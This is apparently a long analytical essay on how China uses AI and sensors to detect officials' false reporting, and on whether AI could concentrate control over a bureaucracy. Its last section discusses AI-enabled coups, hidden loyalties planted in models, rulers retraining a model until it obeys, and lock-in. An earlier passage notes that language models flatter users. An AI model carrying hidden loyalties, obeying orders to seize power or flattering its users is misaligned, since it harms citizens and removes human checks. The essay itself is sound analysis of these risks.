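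The commission has been more careful about language models, saying in June that it would develop them "steadily and prudently". Ma Jiangbo (2026), in *Using AI to Catch Corrupt Officials*, explains that most detection is still done by comparing records with rules written by people. Zhejiang's investigators, for example, turned more than 1,000 past cases into over 300 rules. Language models mainly help with guidance and paperwork.

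Simple rules for comparing records can be enough to catch misreporting. In Ningbo, a city in Zhejiang, a village official was collecting a government subsidy from one department and unemployment benefit from another. Each department's records looked correct until someone compared the two sets. In 2025 investigators in Suihua, in north-eastern China, used DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to find three dead people who were still receiving old-age subsidies. An ordinary program could have found them by comparing the list of recipients with the register of deaths, although Stefanie Kam of RSIS (2025), a Singapore research school, presents the case as the start of a new era.

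Local authorities have built most of these systems separately, and Ma notes that no single national platform connects them. They therefore help provinces and cities watch the levels below them more than they help Beijing watch provinces. One city's system combines data from 27 local bodies to rate the "political ecology" of party committees, roughly how healthy their internal politics are. According to *Technology Empowers Political Supervision*, in the discipline commission's newspaper (2026), the system quickly sends warnings to the committees it monitors. A dishonest committee could respond by altering its records instead of fixing the problem.

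### How good are the results?

The agencies' own figures show that an alert can mean very different things:

| System | Alerts | Leads for investigators | Leads per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang, to August 2025 | 198,000 | 59,000 | 30 |
| Wuhan housing repair funds, from August 2026 | 260 | 65 | 25 |
| Jingmen, in Hubei province | Over 3,900 | 85 | 2 |

Zhejiang also claims that 73% of its alerts proved correct, a figure Ma takes from the discipline commission's newspaper. If it is right, fewer than half of the correct alerts became leads, perhaps because many concerned small errors or several concerned the same case. Jingmen's system, described in Cowhig's translation, may be much less accurate than Zhejiang's, or its staff may define a lead more strictly.

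Zhejiang recovered 1.41 billion yuan, or about 24,000 yuan (roughly $3,500) per lead, so its system seems to find mostly petty theft. Nanning's invented revenue alone was twice the amount Zhejiang recovered.

It is also unclear how much these systems add to ordinary investigation, which might have caught some of the same people. Chinese authorities opened 538,000 discipline cases in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's anti-graft chief stresses anti-corruption work during local inspection* (2026), but that total does not separate cases that began with an alert from those that began with a complaint.

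There is very little independent evidence on whether AI reduces misconduct. The closest to an outcome study is by one of Wang's students, who looked at cities in and around Shanghai that placed public contracts and sales under a single supervisor. Wang says the reform reduced the number of officials involved in job-related crime by about four a year for every 10,000 public employees. But the study measured the effect of reorganising supervision, not of AI. Recorded crime could also have fallen because the new supervisors caught fewer people.

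Shangyu, a district in Zhejiang with a digital platform for monitoring construction, offers weaker evidence. Zhejiang Daily reports that the district spends more than 10 billion yuan a year on public projects but receives fewer than ten complaints a year about misconduct in them. The low number could mean that misconduct is rare, or that people see no point in complaining.

There is better evidence that software can reliably read reports written by honest auditors. In *Measuring Corruption from Text Data*, Muço (2025) built an automatic corruption index from audits of Brazilian municipalities by counting words and phrases that describe irregularities and combining the counts statistically. The index explained 71% to 73% of the variation in the number of corruption cases that human readers found in the same reports. Such a tool could help a central government go through thousands of audits,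 but it would still depend on auditors visiting the municipalities.

To learn how many false reports a system misses, inspectors would have to check a random sample of the reports it did not flag. The Chinese agencies' published figures do not include results from any such check.

### How many alarms would be false?

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that any system of this kind forces a government to choose between accusing many innocent people, if it sets a low threshold for suspicion, and missing many guilty ones, if it sets a high threshold. They add that having people verify every alert creates a bottleneck, which takes away much of the speed that made AI attractive.

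False reports, like allegations against officials, are much more common than the dissidents in their main example, and this changes the result. Let *b* be the share of reports that are false, *s* the share of false reports that the system flags, and *f* the share of honest reports that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are correct is

*bs*/(*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose the system catches 90% of false reports and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. For 100,000 reports, it gives these results:

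| Reports that are false | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 6% | 5,400 | 4,700 | 53% |
| 30% | 27,000 | 3,500 | 89% |

In the first row, misreporting is as rare as dissidents are in Anastasopoulos and Lian's example, and the system is nearly useless. The rate in the third row matches the share of financing companies that auditors found had left the hidden-debt list improperly. Falsification of air pollution data was even more common before automation, when 33 of the 74 cities that Greenstone and colleagues could assess had clearly understated their pollution.

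The objection is much weaker for misreporting than for dissent, but it still applies. If 2% of reports are false, almost three out of four alarms will still be mistaken. A stricter threshold might catch 60% of false reports and flag only 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 reports, that would produce 1,200 true alarms and 980 false ones, but the number of false reports missed would rise from 200 to 800.

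Exact rules can do better than this. Zhejiang's system collected 6.4 billion records and issued 198,000 red alerts. If 27% of those alerts were mistaken, it produced about one false alarm for every 120,000 records. A single check uses several records, so the error rate per check is higher, but it must still be far below 5%. A rule such as "no dead person may receive a pension" rarely flags anyone wrongly, but rules like this catch only the kinds of fraud that someone anticipated.

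Where falsification is common, the larger problem may be finding enough inspectors. If each alarm takes two days to check and an inspector works 220 days a year, checking the 6,700 alarms in the 2% case would take about 61 inspectors a year. Checking the 30,500 alarms in the 30% case would take 277, and most of their work would be confirming correct alarms. Inspectors could start with the largest gaps, but officials would soon learn that small exaggerations were safe.

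False alarms can also harm the people they concern. Wang told Phoenix that some officials who run tenders now hesitate even to hold normal meetings with firms. He argues that an alert is a lead, not evidence, so a system should show why it raised the alert and leave the conclusion to investigators. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can usefully sort leads for people to review, which is how the Chinese agencies say they use it.

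The investigators can be corrupt as well. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (2026) reported that authorities opened cases against 1,685 discipline inspectors in the first half of 2026. These were only 0.3% of all discipline cases, but local officials who have won over the companies running air monitors might also try to win over the people who check the alerts.

### What if the AI learns from false reports?

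Anastasopoulos and Lian's other main objection is that AI trained on local officials' distorted data will reproduce the distortion. Firms that sell AI systems to the government may add to it by overstating how reliable the systems are. Because the output looks precise, leaders may trust it more than they would trust an official.

Suppose every county overstates its output by 10%, and a model learns from these reports how much output to expect for a given amount of electricity. For a county that really produced 100, the model predicts 110. It would accept a report of 110, but if a new leader honestly reports 100, it may flag the report as suspiciously low. More data from the same counties would make the model more confident in its wrong prediction.

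False alarms matter least where many officials lie, but a model also has the fewest honest reports to learn from there.

*Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, warns that machine learning can create a loop in which a government's beliefs shape the data, and the data then seem to confirm those beliefs. For example, if police patrol one district more heavily, they record more crime there, and a model trained on those records sends them back to the same district. Autocracies have fewer independent critics who might notice the mistake.

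A model trained on past corruption cases could go wrong in the same way, because it would learn only from the conduct of officials who were caught. If inspectors had always left a leader's allies alone, the model would have no examples of how those allies behaved and might classify their conduct as normal.

In the working paper *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, the political scientist Eddie Yang tested a version of the problem with data on Chinese censorship. Under repression, people avoid writing what they think, so their posts contain less information for a model to learn from. Yang found that AI censored less accurately after more censorship and repression. The drop was larger during crises, when people became more open. Adding more data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem, but data from freer societies helped.

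Yang's finding concerns what people write, so it applies most directly to officials' reports and citizens' complaints. Fear does not change the readings from electricity meters or satellites. The finding about outside data also suggests that training the model on information the distortion has not affected could help.

Greenstone and colleagues trained their neural network only on pollution readings taken after monitoring was automated. Had they trained it on the old readings, it would have learned to predict the officials' numbers. For economic output, a government could send trustworthy inspectors to a few hundred randomly chosen counties, establish the true figures there and train a model on them. Random choice matters because a model trained only on counties that already looked suspicious would learn little about the others.

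An independent benchmark answers the objection only if it measures something closely related to what officials report, that relationship stays stable, and officials can't influence the benchmark after they learn how the centre uses it. The relationship may change if a county's industries change. Satellite images of crops or smoke meet the third condition, but satellite images don't show debt or the terms of a contract.

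A government can survey citizens about things that leave no physical trace. Zhejiang's statistics bureau runs an online survey platform based on DeepSeek. The platform had collected more than 17 million responses by the end of 2025, according to China Information News. County officials do not handle the answers, so the province could compare them with the counties' own reports. But a provincial agency runs the platform, so Beijing would have less reason to treat the answers as independent when judging the province. Yang's problem also applies here, because frightened citizens may give safe answers.

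The objection is weakest for exact rules, because they do not learn from old reports. Comparing a pension list with a register of deaths works no matter how many officials lied in the past, as long as somebody recorded the deaths correctly.

### When local officials have AI too

Language models also help people write false reports. An official can ask one for a convincing account of an inspection that never took place, with minutes, a list of problems and a plan to correct them. Image generators can produce the photographs, which would be harder to detect than the reused pictures that exposed fake attendance in India. There seem to be no reliable measurements of how often officials do this.

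AI-written documents would weaken several existing checks. Systems that screen tenders look for bids with suspiciously similar wording, but a firm submitting five bids under different names could use a language model to reword each one. A short program can also invent figures that fit Benford's law. Lü Qian expects people who rig bids to keep changing their methods as the systems get better at detecting them.

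In the exaggeration model, AI monitoring raises *p*, the chance of detection, while AI forgery lowers *k*, the difficulty of faking. With the values used earlier, raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.4 cut exaggeration from 2 to 0.5. If AI forgery then lowered *k* from 4 to 1, exaggeration would return to 2. But if *p* reached 0.5, the expected penalty would equal the gain from lying, and officials would have no reason to exaggerate, however easy forgery became.

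Easy forgery is therefore most dangerous where inspectors rely on documents that the official supplies. A language model can write a convincing invoice, but it can't add a payment to the customer's bank records or a nonexistent road to a satellite operator's images. As forged documents improve, a government has more reason to rely on site visits and on records held by someone with no interest in helping the official.

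Even without AI, digital reporting can also produce false information when staff are required to report too much. Many Chinese cities divide neighbourhoods into small grids and have a worker report on each one. In a study of this system in one city district, Huang and Ding (2022) cite earlier research in which staff concealed data, staged scenes for inspectors and invented records to fill the files. As a result, much of the data had little practical use.

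China calls such work for show "formalism", and the central government has campaigned against it for years. In November 2026 state television's *Focus Interview* still described it as stubborn and frequent, and said some places were hiding misconduct from their superiors. An account of the Zhejiang survey platform in China Information News lists the burden of repeatedly reporting the same information among the problems the platform should solve.

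A language model could relieve honest staff of much of this paperwork. But the time it takes people to write reports is one of the few natural limits on how much superiors ask for, and a language model would remove it. A county could then send up ten times as many reports without its staff visiting any more villages.

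## Would the centre want the truth, and use it well?

Central governments usually want true figures for themselves but are less willing to publish them. Knowing more about local officials can also lead central governments to manage those officials worse. The evidence comes from satellite images, economic theory and the Chinese Communist Party's own complaints about its officials, and hardly any of it concerns AI or sensors.

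### Governments that publish false figures

Luis Martínez's study of night lights covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. It places each country on a scale from democracy to autocracy using political freedom ratings from Freedom House, an American research organisation. If all governments report honestly, the same increase in light should accompany about the same GDP growth everywhere. For example, if light grows by 10% and democracies typically report 3% GDP growth but similar autocracies report 4%, the autocracies are probably overstating growth by a third.

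The real gap was about 35%, which would turn true growth of 2% into reported growth of 2.7%, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary. It remained after Martínez accounted for differences in wealth and economic structure, and it was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate. Martínez adds in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez exposes way dictators exaggerate economic performance* (2022) that the exaggeration was concentrated in public investment and government consumption. Trade figures, which other countries can check, showed no such exaggeration. Only five of the 20 fastest-growing countries were democracies in the official figures, compared with ten after Martínez's correction.

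Lights follow GDP only loosely, especially outside cities, but that alone would not make autocracies look worse than democracies. The bigger problem is that the study cannot show who falsified the figures. If local officials inflate investment and the national bureau adds up their figures, national growth will be too high even if nobody in the capital lied. Chen and colleagues found that local investment figures in China were inflated, among other figures.

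Even a government that lies to the public needs the truth for its own decisions. It may take too much grain if it believes an invented harvest, or borrow too much if it believes invented revenue. It can keep one set of figures for publication and another for its own use. In August 2023 China's statistics bureau stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate, which had reached a record 21.3%, and in January 2024 it resumed publication with a measure that left out students. The leadership could still have seen the old figures.

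But the people who compile the private figures must feel safe doing so. The Soviet census of 1937 found fewer people than Stalin wanted, and the authorities executed the officials in charge. Whoever ran the next census had an obvious reason to find more. Even when sensors collect the data, the people who interpret the readings might have the same fear. Keeping the figures private also prevents the outside checks that helped with air pollution.

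### When ignorance is convenient

Chinese security agencies have long tolerated complaints about local officials because such complaints draw anger away from national leaders. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, argues that this will become harder if Beijing builds a national "digital brain" and citizens can see that it shows the centre what happens in every province. They could then ask why the centre does nothing about grievances it knows about.

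The protests of November 2022 give this some support. After ten people died in a fire in Ürümqi, in the far west, the largest crowds gathered more than 3,000 km away in Shanghai. Many blamed the zero-Covid lockdowns, which everyone knew were Beijing's policy, so Beijing could not leave local officials to take the blame. But those protesters objected to what Beijing had ordered, and it's less clear that people would blame it as much for problems it merely knew about. Weber predicts that blame would move but doesn't measure how far.

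The centre can also monitor in secret, or use what it learns to put the blame more firmly on local officials, as Beijing did in 2026 when it publicised Nanning's invented revenue and similar cases. Blaming them works best when they have plainly disobeyed, and less well when they lied to meet a target set from above.

Monitoring without punishment also does harm inside the bureaucracy, so a centre that does not intend to act on fraud may be better off not looking for it. Officials who know that Beijing can see a fraud, and notice that nobody is punished, will conclude that Beijing accepts it. In the exaggeration model, certain detection with no penalty gives *m* = 10/4 = 2.5, which is worse than the 2 that resulted from weak monitoring with a real penalty.

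### Control can drive out local knowledge

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes the right to make a decision (formal authority) from actual control over it (real authority). A ministry may have the right to choose every county's irrigation project, but if only the county knows which valleys flood, the ministry will approve whatever the county proposes, and the county has the real authority.

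The county has a reason to study its valleys, but it gains less from doing so, and studies them less, once the ministry knows enough to overrule it.

Suppose the ministry knows the best project with probability *E* and gains 100 from choosing it. Otherwise it accepts the county's proposal, which is worth only 80 to the ministry because their aims differ a little. The county finds a good proposal with probability 0.9(1 − *E*), since it works less hard when its proposals count less often. The ministry's expected gain is

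100*E* + 72(1 − *E*)².

| Ministry knows the best project | County finds a good proposal | Ministry's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of the time | 90% | 72 |
| 30% | 63% | 65 |
| 60% | 36% | 72 |
| 90% | 9% | 91 |

With these invented numbers, moderately better information makes the ministry worse off, and it benefits only if it knows the best project more than 61% of the time. Aghion and Tirole point out that a superior with too many subordinates to supervise can encourage initiative, because subordinates know they will mostly be left alone. Cheap AI monitoring would take away that assurance.

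Very good information may make up for the lost initiative, as in the last row, but that requires much more than catching false reports. An air monitor can show that a city's air is dirty, but not which boilers the city could replace most cheaply.

### Effort moves to what the centre measures

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) deals with people with several tasks, only some of which their superiors can measure. Rewarding the measured tasks more strongly draws effort away from the others.

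Suppose a mayor has 40 hours a week to divide between public squares and underground pipes, and the benefit from each is the square root of the hours spent on it, so extra hours help less and less. An even split produces about 4.5 from each, or 8.9 in total. If superiors start measuring and rewarding squares, the mayor might spend 36 hours on them and four on pipes. Squares then produce 6 and pipes 2, for a total of 8. Although every figure the centre receives is true, its measure rises by a third while the city becomes about 10% worse off.

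Chinese leaders make much the same complaint. In an article for the People's Daily in November 2026, vice-premier He Lifeng criticised officials who favour tall buildings, avenues and squares over underground pipes. He wrote that others put their energy into leaving traces of their work, which they offer in place of results.

Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests rewarding officials less for squares, or giving responsibility for the pipes to a different official who isn't judged on squares. AI can also help if it makes neglected work measurable, for example by detecting leaks. But if it only measures squares more precisely, and the centre therefore rewards them more, it makes the problem worse.

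### Watching results or watching everything

*Motivating Careerists* (Liqun Liu, 2026) examines how much of an official's work the centre should watch. In its model, a local official knows whether a reform suits the area, but the centre does not. The official decides whether to launch the reform and how hard to work on it. An unsuitable reform always fails, and a suitable one succeeds with a probability equal to the official's effort. Willing officials want a successful reform, while reluctant ones would rather change nothing. Both types want to keep their jobs.

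The table applies Liu's formulas to one case, in which a successful reform is worth 1 to a willing official, keeping the job is worth 5 to any official, and effort *e* reduces the official's payoff by 4*e*².

| What the centre sees | Who launches the reform | Success of suitable reforms, willing officials | Success of suitable reforms, reluctant officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision only | Everyone, suitable or not | 25% | 0% |
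| Decision and result | Everyone, if suitable | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Decision, result and effort | Willing officials, if suitable | 100% | No reform |

The centre clearly does worst when it sees only the decision to reform, because officials then launch reforms for show and neglect them. Seeing results helps a great deal. The centre keeps officials who succeed, since success suggests that they were willing to reform, so even reluctant officials work to make reforms succeed.

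If the centre also sees effort, it can no longer credibly threaten to punish failure. An official who works hard and fails through bad luck has already proved willing, so the centre would want to keep that official. Officials therefore concentrate on looking diligent. The last row shows the better of two possible outcomes. In the other, all officials launch the reform and work equally hard on it, including those who know it will fail.

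With these values, a centre that cares only about policy does better by watching results alone if fewer than half of its officials are willing. If more than half are, watching everything is better, provided it avoids the bad outcome.

Liu also argues that ordering a reform is better than delegating the decision only if four conditions hold together: officials are unlikely to share the centre's aims, the reform is likely to be suitable, the centre can enforce excellent work, and finding out which officials share its aims matters little. AI monitoring could help with enforcement. But if half of all areas are unsuited to a reform, half of the reforms will fail even with perfect enforcement. AI would change the comparison between ordering and delegating only if it also supplied the missing local knowledge.

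This is mainly a warning about cameras, location logs and compulsory progress reports. It is not an argument against air monitors, since Liu assumes that the centre sees true results. Bihar's payment reform made records easier to check while reducing control from above. Liu notes a practical obstacle in China, where local officials usually stay in a post for less than three years and often leave before the results arrive.

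### Why Beijing also blames its targets

Beijing's 2026 campaign on the "correct view of political performance" treated falsification as partly a fault in how superiors judge officials. It concentrated on leaders from county level upwards, especially the chief official in each place, according to Xinhua's *CPC launches education campaign to promote sound performance mindset* (2026). The Star's *Why is the Communist Party of China warning cadres about their performance?* (2026) reports that these leaders had to correct faults in how they assessed their subordinates as well as in their own work.

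In his commentary on the false output figures in Fujian, Zhang puts most of the blame on officials who believe that good numbers bring promotion. But he also blames rigid, unrealistic evaluations that stress totals and growth rates and leave lower-level officials to make up the shortfall with invented data. Better detection would not remove that pressure, because if inspectors caught a county leader faking figures to meet an impossible target, the next leader would face the same target.

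So far the campaign has produced more teaching than new evaluation rules. Henan's decision to stop ranking places on outside investment is one of the few concrete changes to a target. According to a state television commentary from November, the party's Central Committee called in the autumn for training newly appointed leaders, especially chief officials.

He Lifeng's article appeared more than three months after the campaign's scheduled end in July, and it still lists evaluation among the things to improve. He wants assessors to consider less visible achievements and how officials deal with problems they inherited. He also suggests exploring handover lists that record a place's debt risks and unpaid obligations when its leader changes. This could help with the problem of short terms in office, because a new leader would have a reason to expose hidden debt before becoming responsible for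 it.

The article also concedes that some officials still follow the saying "numbers make officials, and officials make numbers", and fake figures for investment, foreign trade and new businesses. No published measure shows whether falsification has fallen.

He Lifeng proposes making evaluation results count for more in promotions. In the exaggeration model this raises *B*, the reward for a good report, so it could even give officials more reason to fake good results on whatever the new criteria turn out to be.

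### Would softer targets do more than better sensors?

In the exaggeration model, cutting *B* from 10 to 4 reduces exaggeration from 2 to 0.5, as does raising the chance of detection from 10% to 40%. With detection at 40%, cutting *B* from 10 to just 8 is enough to end exaggeration.

Reducing the reward for good figures also weakens the motive for honest work. A mayor who gains less from a good pollution figure has less reason to fake it, but also less reason to clean the air. Better detection does not have this drawback, and in Nian's version of the model it moves effort from faking to real work.

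"Softer" can mean vaguer criteria as well as smaller rewards. If superiors judge officials on broad qualities such as public service, an official can impress them with staged visits and well-written plans. *Redefining the correct view of performance*, from ORCA, an Indian research organisation that studies China, warns that the new criteria may encourage this kind of symbolic compliance. In November 2026, the discipline commission's newspaper proposed that the public regularly judge officials through hotlines and opinion surveys. This would bring in people who know whether the pipes work, but it would also give local officials more reason to discourage complaints.

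No study has directly compared softer targets with better sensors. There is good evidence that rewards cause false reporting. Governments exaggerated more for the vaccine that GAVI paid for, and Chinese cities hired the operators of their own monitors mainly when the party secretary could still hope for promotion. There is almost no evidence that China's new criteria reduce false reporting, whereas automatic air monitors had a large and measurable effect.

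For pollution, then, sensors are probably the better investment, because the centre can keep rewarding cleaner air. For figures such as outside investment, which no instrument can measure and officials can easily arrange, reducing or dropping the target would probably help more. The centre could still have its own survey teams estimate the figure from a random sample of firms, and it could promise not to rank anyone by the result, though local officials would have to believe the promise.

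## How concentrated could control over a bureaucracy equipped with AI become?

If AI only monitors officials, a ruler gets better information, but officials still do the work of government and so keep much of the power. Control could become far more concentrated if AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, did that work instead. No national government is known to have done this. The empirical evidence comes from sensors, data links and older automated systems, and the claims about AI agents are forecasts.

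### How officials limit a ruler

Officials can withhold information, as Wuhan officials did with the city's suspected cases. They can also delay an order, refuse it or interpret it in their own way. For example, when Beijing wanted cleaner cities, many cities cleaned the air mainly around their monitoring stations.

Open refusal is rare because it is dangerous. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other officers led the troops in. Refusal and delay work better when many people take part. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, troops entered the parliament building, but many moved slowly. A commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out, which the troops never did. Lawmakers voted against martial law within three hours of his declaration.

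Monitoring directly weakens only officials' power to withhold information, and only about things that an instrument or database can record. It also makes delay riskier, because a superior with live data can soon see that nothing has happened. But a data feed can't carry out an order that an official refuses to carry out.

In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei argues that officials' reluctance is a protection, because autocrats need humans to carry out their orders and humans often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. The Great Leap Forward is a reason not to rely too much on this reluctance. Provincial leaders who could hope for promotion took more grain from their farmers than those who could not, and more people died in their provinces.

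### Three ways to combine officials and AI

How much of this dependence remains depends on what a government uses AI for.

| Arrangement | Who can distort information? | Who can refuse? | Who controls the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines watch officials | Officials, and whoever runs the machines | Officials, at greater risk | Agencies and companies that run the monitors |
| AI drafts or checks officials' decisions | Also whoever chooses what the AI reads | Officials with enough time and knowledge to reject a draft | Whoever sets the AI's instructions and sources |
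| AI agents do officials' work | Data suppliers, developers, operators and the AI itself | The AI, if its training makes it refuse, and the remaining staff | Whoever can instruct and retrain the AI |

China's automatic air monitors belong in the first row. Much of what governments now do with language models belongs in the second, and the third is still mostly a plan.

### Can the centre see past local officials?

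Weber expects machines to give China's leaders a direct view of events, without reports that pass through layers of bureaucrats. Local officials could no longer play down riots and accidents or exaggerate their successes to win promotion, an incentive that machines, at least for now, do not have.

The central government still has an incomplete view of the country. Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, with about 109 million people, have begun sharing data across provincial borders, and so have Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, with 174 million. The two groups together have about a fifth of China's population. Information from Tibet still reaches the central government through several levels of officials.

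The air monitors support Weber's claim for things that an instrument can measure. But much of the false reporting in China concerns revenue, debt and investment, which cameras can't record. Local governments also pay for about 85% of China's spending on domestic security, according to China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), so the officials whose reports Beijing wants to check often buy and maintain the cameras. Beijing could take over the cost, as it did with the air monitoring stations in 2016, but some cities then won over the companies that ran the stations.

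Authorities with good surveillance can also misjudge what they see. In 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan began cycling the 65 km from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng at night. According to Weber, the authorities watched the rides for weeks through cameras and drones, were surprised by how popular they became, and then abruptly stopped them. The authorities knew where the cyclists were but had misjudged what they would do next.

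Minxin Pei, a political scientist who studies China's surveillance of its citizens, thinks this surveillance depends more on people than on technology. In the China Leadership Monitor interview, Pei estimates that 9.8 to 15.4 million people act as general informants, mostly without pay. To have as many secret police per head as East Germany did, China would need about 8.5 million, but its entire uniformed police force is about 2 million. Informants and local officials make up the difference by visiting people, checking where they are and noticing what cameras miss. A mask can defeat face recognition, and police can't use a phone to track someone who leaves it at home.

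Pei's estimates come from local yearbooks, and he acknowledges that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part of the system works. AI agents have also improved greatly since he gave the interview in 2024. Weber accepts that Pei is right about the present but expects drones, driverless vehicles and robots to take over more of the physical work. As of Weber's October 2025 article, robots in China could already patrol and identify suspicious behaviour but could not arrest anyone.

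The other obstacle Pei describes may be harder for technology to overcome. In *China's Sentinel State*, an interview with Parete (2024), he explains that a single large agency like East Germany's Stasi could threaten the party that created it. China therefore divides surveillance among several agencies and many civilian bodies. This also gives leaders more than one account of events, so no single agency can easily deceive them.

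As Weber describes it, a national AI system could give leaders another independent account. But if every agency fed its data into the same system and relied on the same analysis, leaders would get one account under several agencies' names. The agency running the system would then have the kind of power that the party has tried not to give anyone. Rulers therefore have to accept either less complete information or more powerful subordinates.

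### When AI drafts the decision

A ruler can lose control even if no one disobeys. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) distinguishes the formal right to decide from the practical ability to govern, much as Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal from real authority. Niu argues that the practical ability moves to whoever selects and ranks the documents and drafts the decision.

In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to rule alone, but no one person could read all the reports from the provinces. Later emperors relied on secretaries who attached a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could reject any proposal, but then he had to study the matter and write a new reply, while approving it took a few strokes of red ink. In practice, the secretaries made many of the decisions.

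An official who uses AI to draft decisions can end up in the emperor's position. Suppose the official has to decide 60 cases in an eight-hour day. If checking a draft properly takes 40 minutes, the official can check at most 12. The AI and the people who set it up have in effect made the other 48 decisions, even though the official signed them.

The official also has an incentive to approve the AI's recommendations. An official who wrongly overrides the AI has to explain why, but one who follows it can blame the system if it is wrong. Niu adds that language models tend to agree with their users. A minister who asks whether a favourite policy is working may get the same flattering answer from the AI as from a nervous subordinate.

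Niu points to two scandals involving earlier automated systems, not language models. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Staff could in theory review each case, but they rarely overcame the presumption of guilt once the algorithm had flagged a family.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic. It spread people's yearly income evenly across fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported to the welfare office. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months of work and nothing in the next six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those when they were rightly claiming benefits. The government then demanded money back, and recipients had to prove they did not owe it.

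A royal commission found that government lawyers had doubted the legality of Australia's automated scheme before it began, so officials had a warning and did not act on it. Niu therefore puts too much of the blame on the software in arguing that it shielded the cabinet from the results of its policy.

To test the argument more widely, Niu compared ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. When a country's score on a United Nations index of online public services rose by a tenth of the scale, the chance that a public database recorded any AI failure there the following year fell by about ten percentage points. The plausible range for that fall is roughly zero to 20 points. A second version of the test gives a clearer result but relies on only six countries, because the other four had recorded failures either every year or never.

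This is weak evidence that AI hides failures from leaders. The database depends on press reports, and it includes failures at private companies, which are failures that a government's online services would hardly affect. Niu also acknowledges that the countries with fewer recorded failures may actually have had fewer.

The argument is worth taking seriously mainly because a leader who sees no problems on a screen can't tell whether the system has solved them or left them out. An independent benchmark can sometimes settle the question, as satellite measurements did for China's air pollution. A government that lets AI prepare its decisions therefore needs a way to check a sample of them against evidence that the AI did not select.

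### What if AI agents did the work?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give a reason why organisations might want to centralise even if nobody is trying to gain power. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because people on the spot hold much of the useful knowledge and nobody can collect it all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this objection by turning know-how into data that headquarters can copy and by letting headquarters process far more data at once.

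An early example is Mrs. Fields, an American chain of cookie shops. In the 1980s, its headquarters used software to tell each shop manager when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples, and the manager's job was to carry out these instructions.

In their model, headquarters oversees *N* local units but can process information from only *K* of them. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a local manager's extra effort by *λ*. Without headquarters, the manager could produce only a share *α* of the uncoordinated value. Central control is certain to be better if

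*λ* > (*N*/*K*)(1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 units and *α* is 0.2. If headquarters can process information from half of them, coordination has to multiply the value of local effort by more than 2.4 to guarantee that centralising is worthwhile. If AI lets headquarters process information from all 100, a multiplier of just over 1.2 is enough.

The model describes firms, and in it local knowledge reaches headquarters intact once it becomes transferable. In a government, local officials can distort that knowledge before it is sent. China's direct reporting platform recorded firms' output in a form that Beijing could copy and process, but officials in Fujian told firms what to enter. Bihar's payment reform fits the model better. Once the state had workers' names in a database, it could take decisions away from two tiers of officials and save money.

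Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that humans may keep an advantage in rare situations and that local decisions may work better in turbulent times, but they expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. The first weeks of an epidemic, for example, are both rare and turbulent.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that if AI could do all human work, so that rulers no longer needed people's cooperation, a regime could stay in place for an extremely long time. Today's rulers grow old, their successors want different things, and their subordinates may turn against them. AI systems, by contrast, can be copied exactly, and the copies can check one another for unwanted changes in their goals.

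*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a nearer danger. Even dictators now need soldiers and officials to obey them, so those people can stop a seizure of power by refusing. If AI replaced enough of them, a leader could make the AI systems loyal to one person instead of to the law. A developer or an intruder could also give the AI a hidden loyalty, or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself.

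Copies of a single AI model are more likely than human officials to all respond to an order in the same way. Suppose an order needs 10,000 officials, and each has a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others. About 2,000 will refuse, and the ruler will almost certainly notice. Now suppose 10,000 copies of one model do the work, and there is a 20% chance that the model's training makes it refuse such an order. There is then an 80% chance that no copy refuses and the order is carried out.

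Real officials are less independent than those in this example, since they watch what colleagues do, and copies of a model may respond differently to different wordings of an order. But the example suggests that a ruler could test an order on a single copy in private, then reword the order or retrain the model until it complied. A ruler could not privately test whether a whole army would refuse an order.

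The evidence on monitors can't settle whether AI will concentrate control over a bureaucracy, because monitors only measure, but it helps show which obstacles AI agents would remove. A shortage of inspectors limits what governments can do with alerts, and agents could examine every alert and prepare every fine. But they couldn't stop illegal logging in the Amazon without people or robots on the ground. They also wouldn't help if a government chose not to act, as Karnataka's did when its fingerprint readers showed that doctors were absent.

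A few cities have begun to use AI agents. In March 2025 the technology company Lenovo introduced a city management system in which one agent coordinates others that handle matters such as transport and commerce. Yichang, in Hubei province, and Wuyishan, in Fujian, were the first two cities to adopt it. Weber reports that people there still set the goals and approve crucial decisions, though he thinks the system may soon work without them. His sources are accounts of the launch, which are better evidence of what the system is for than of how well it works.

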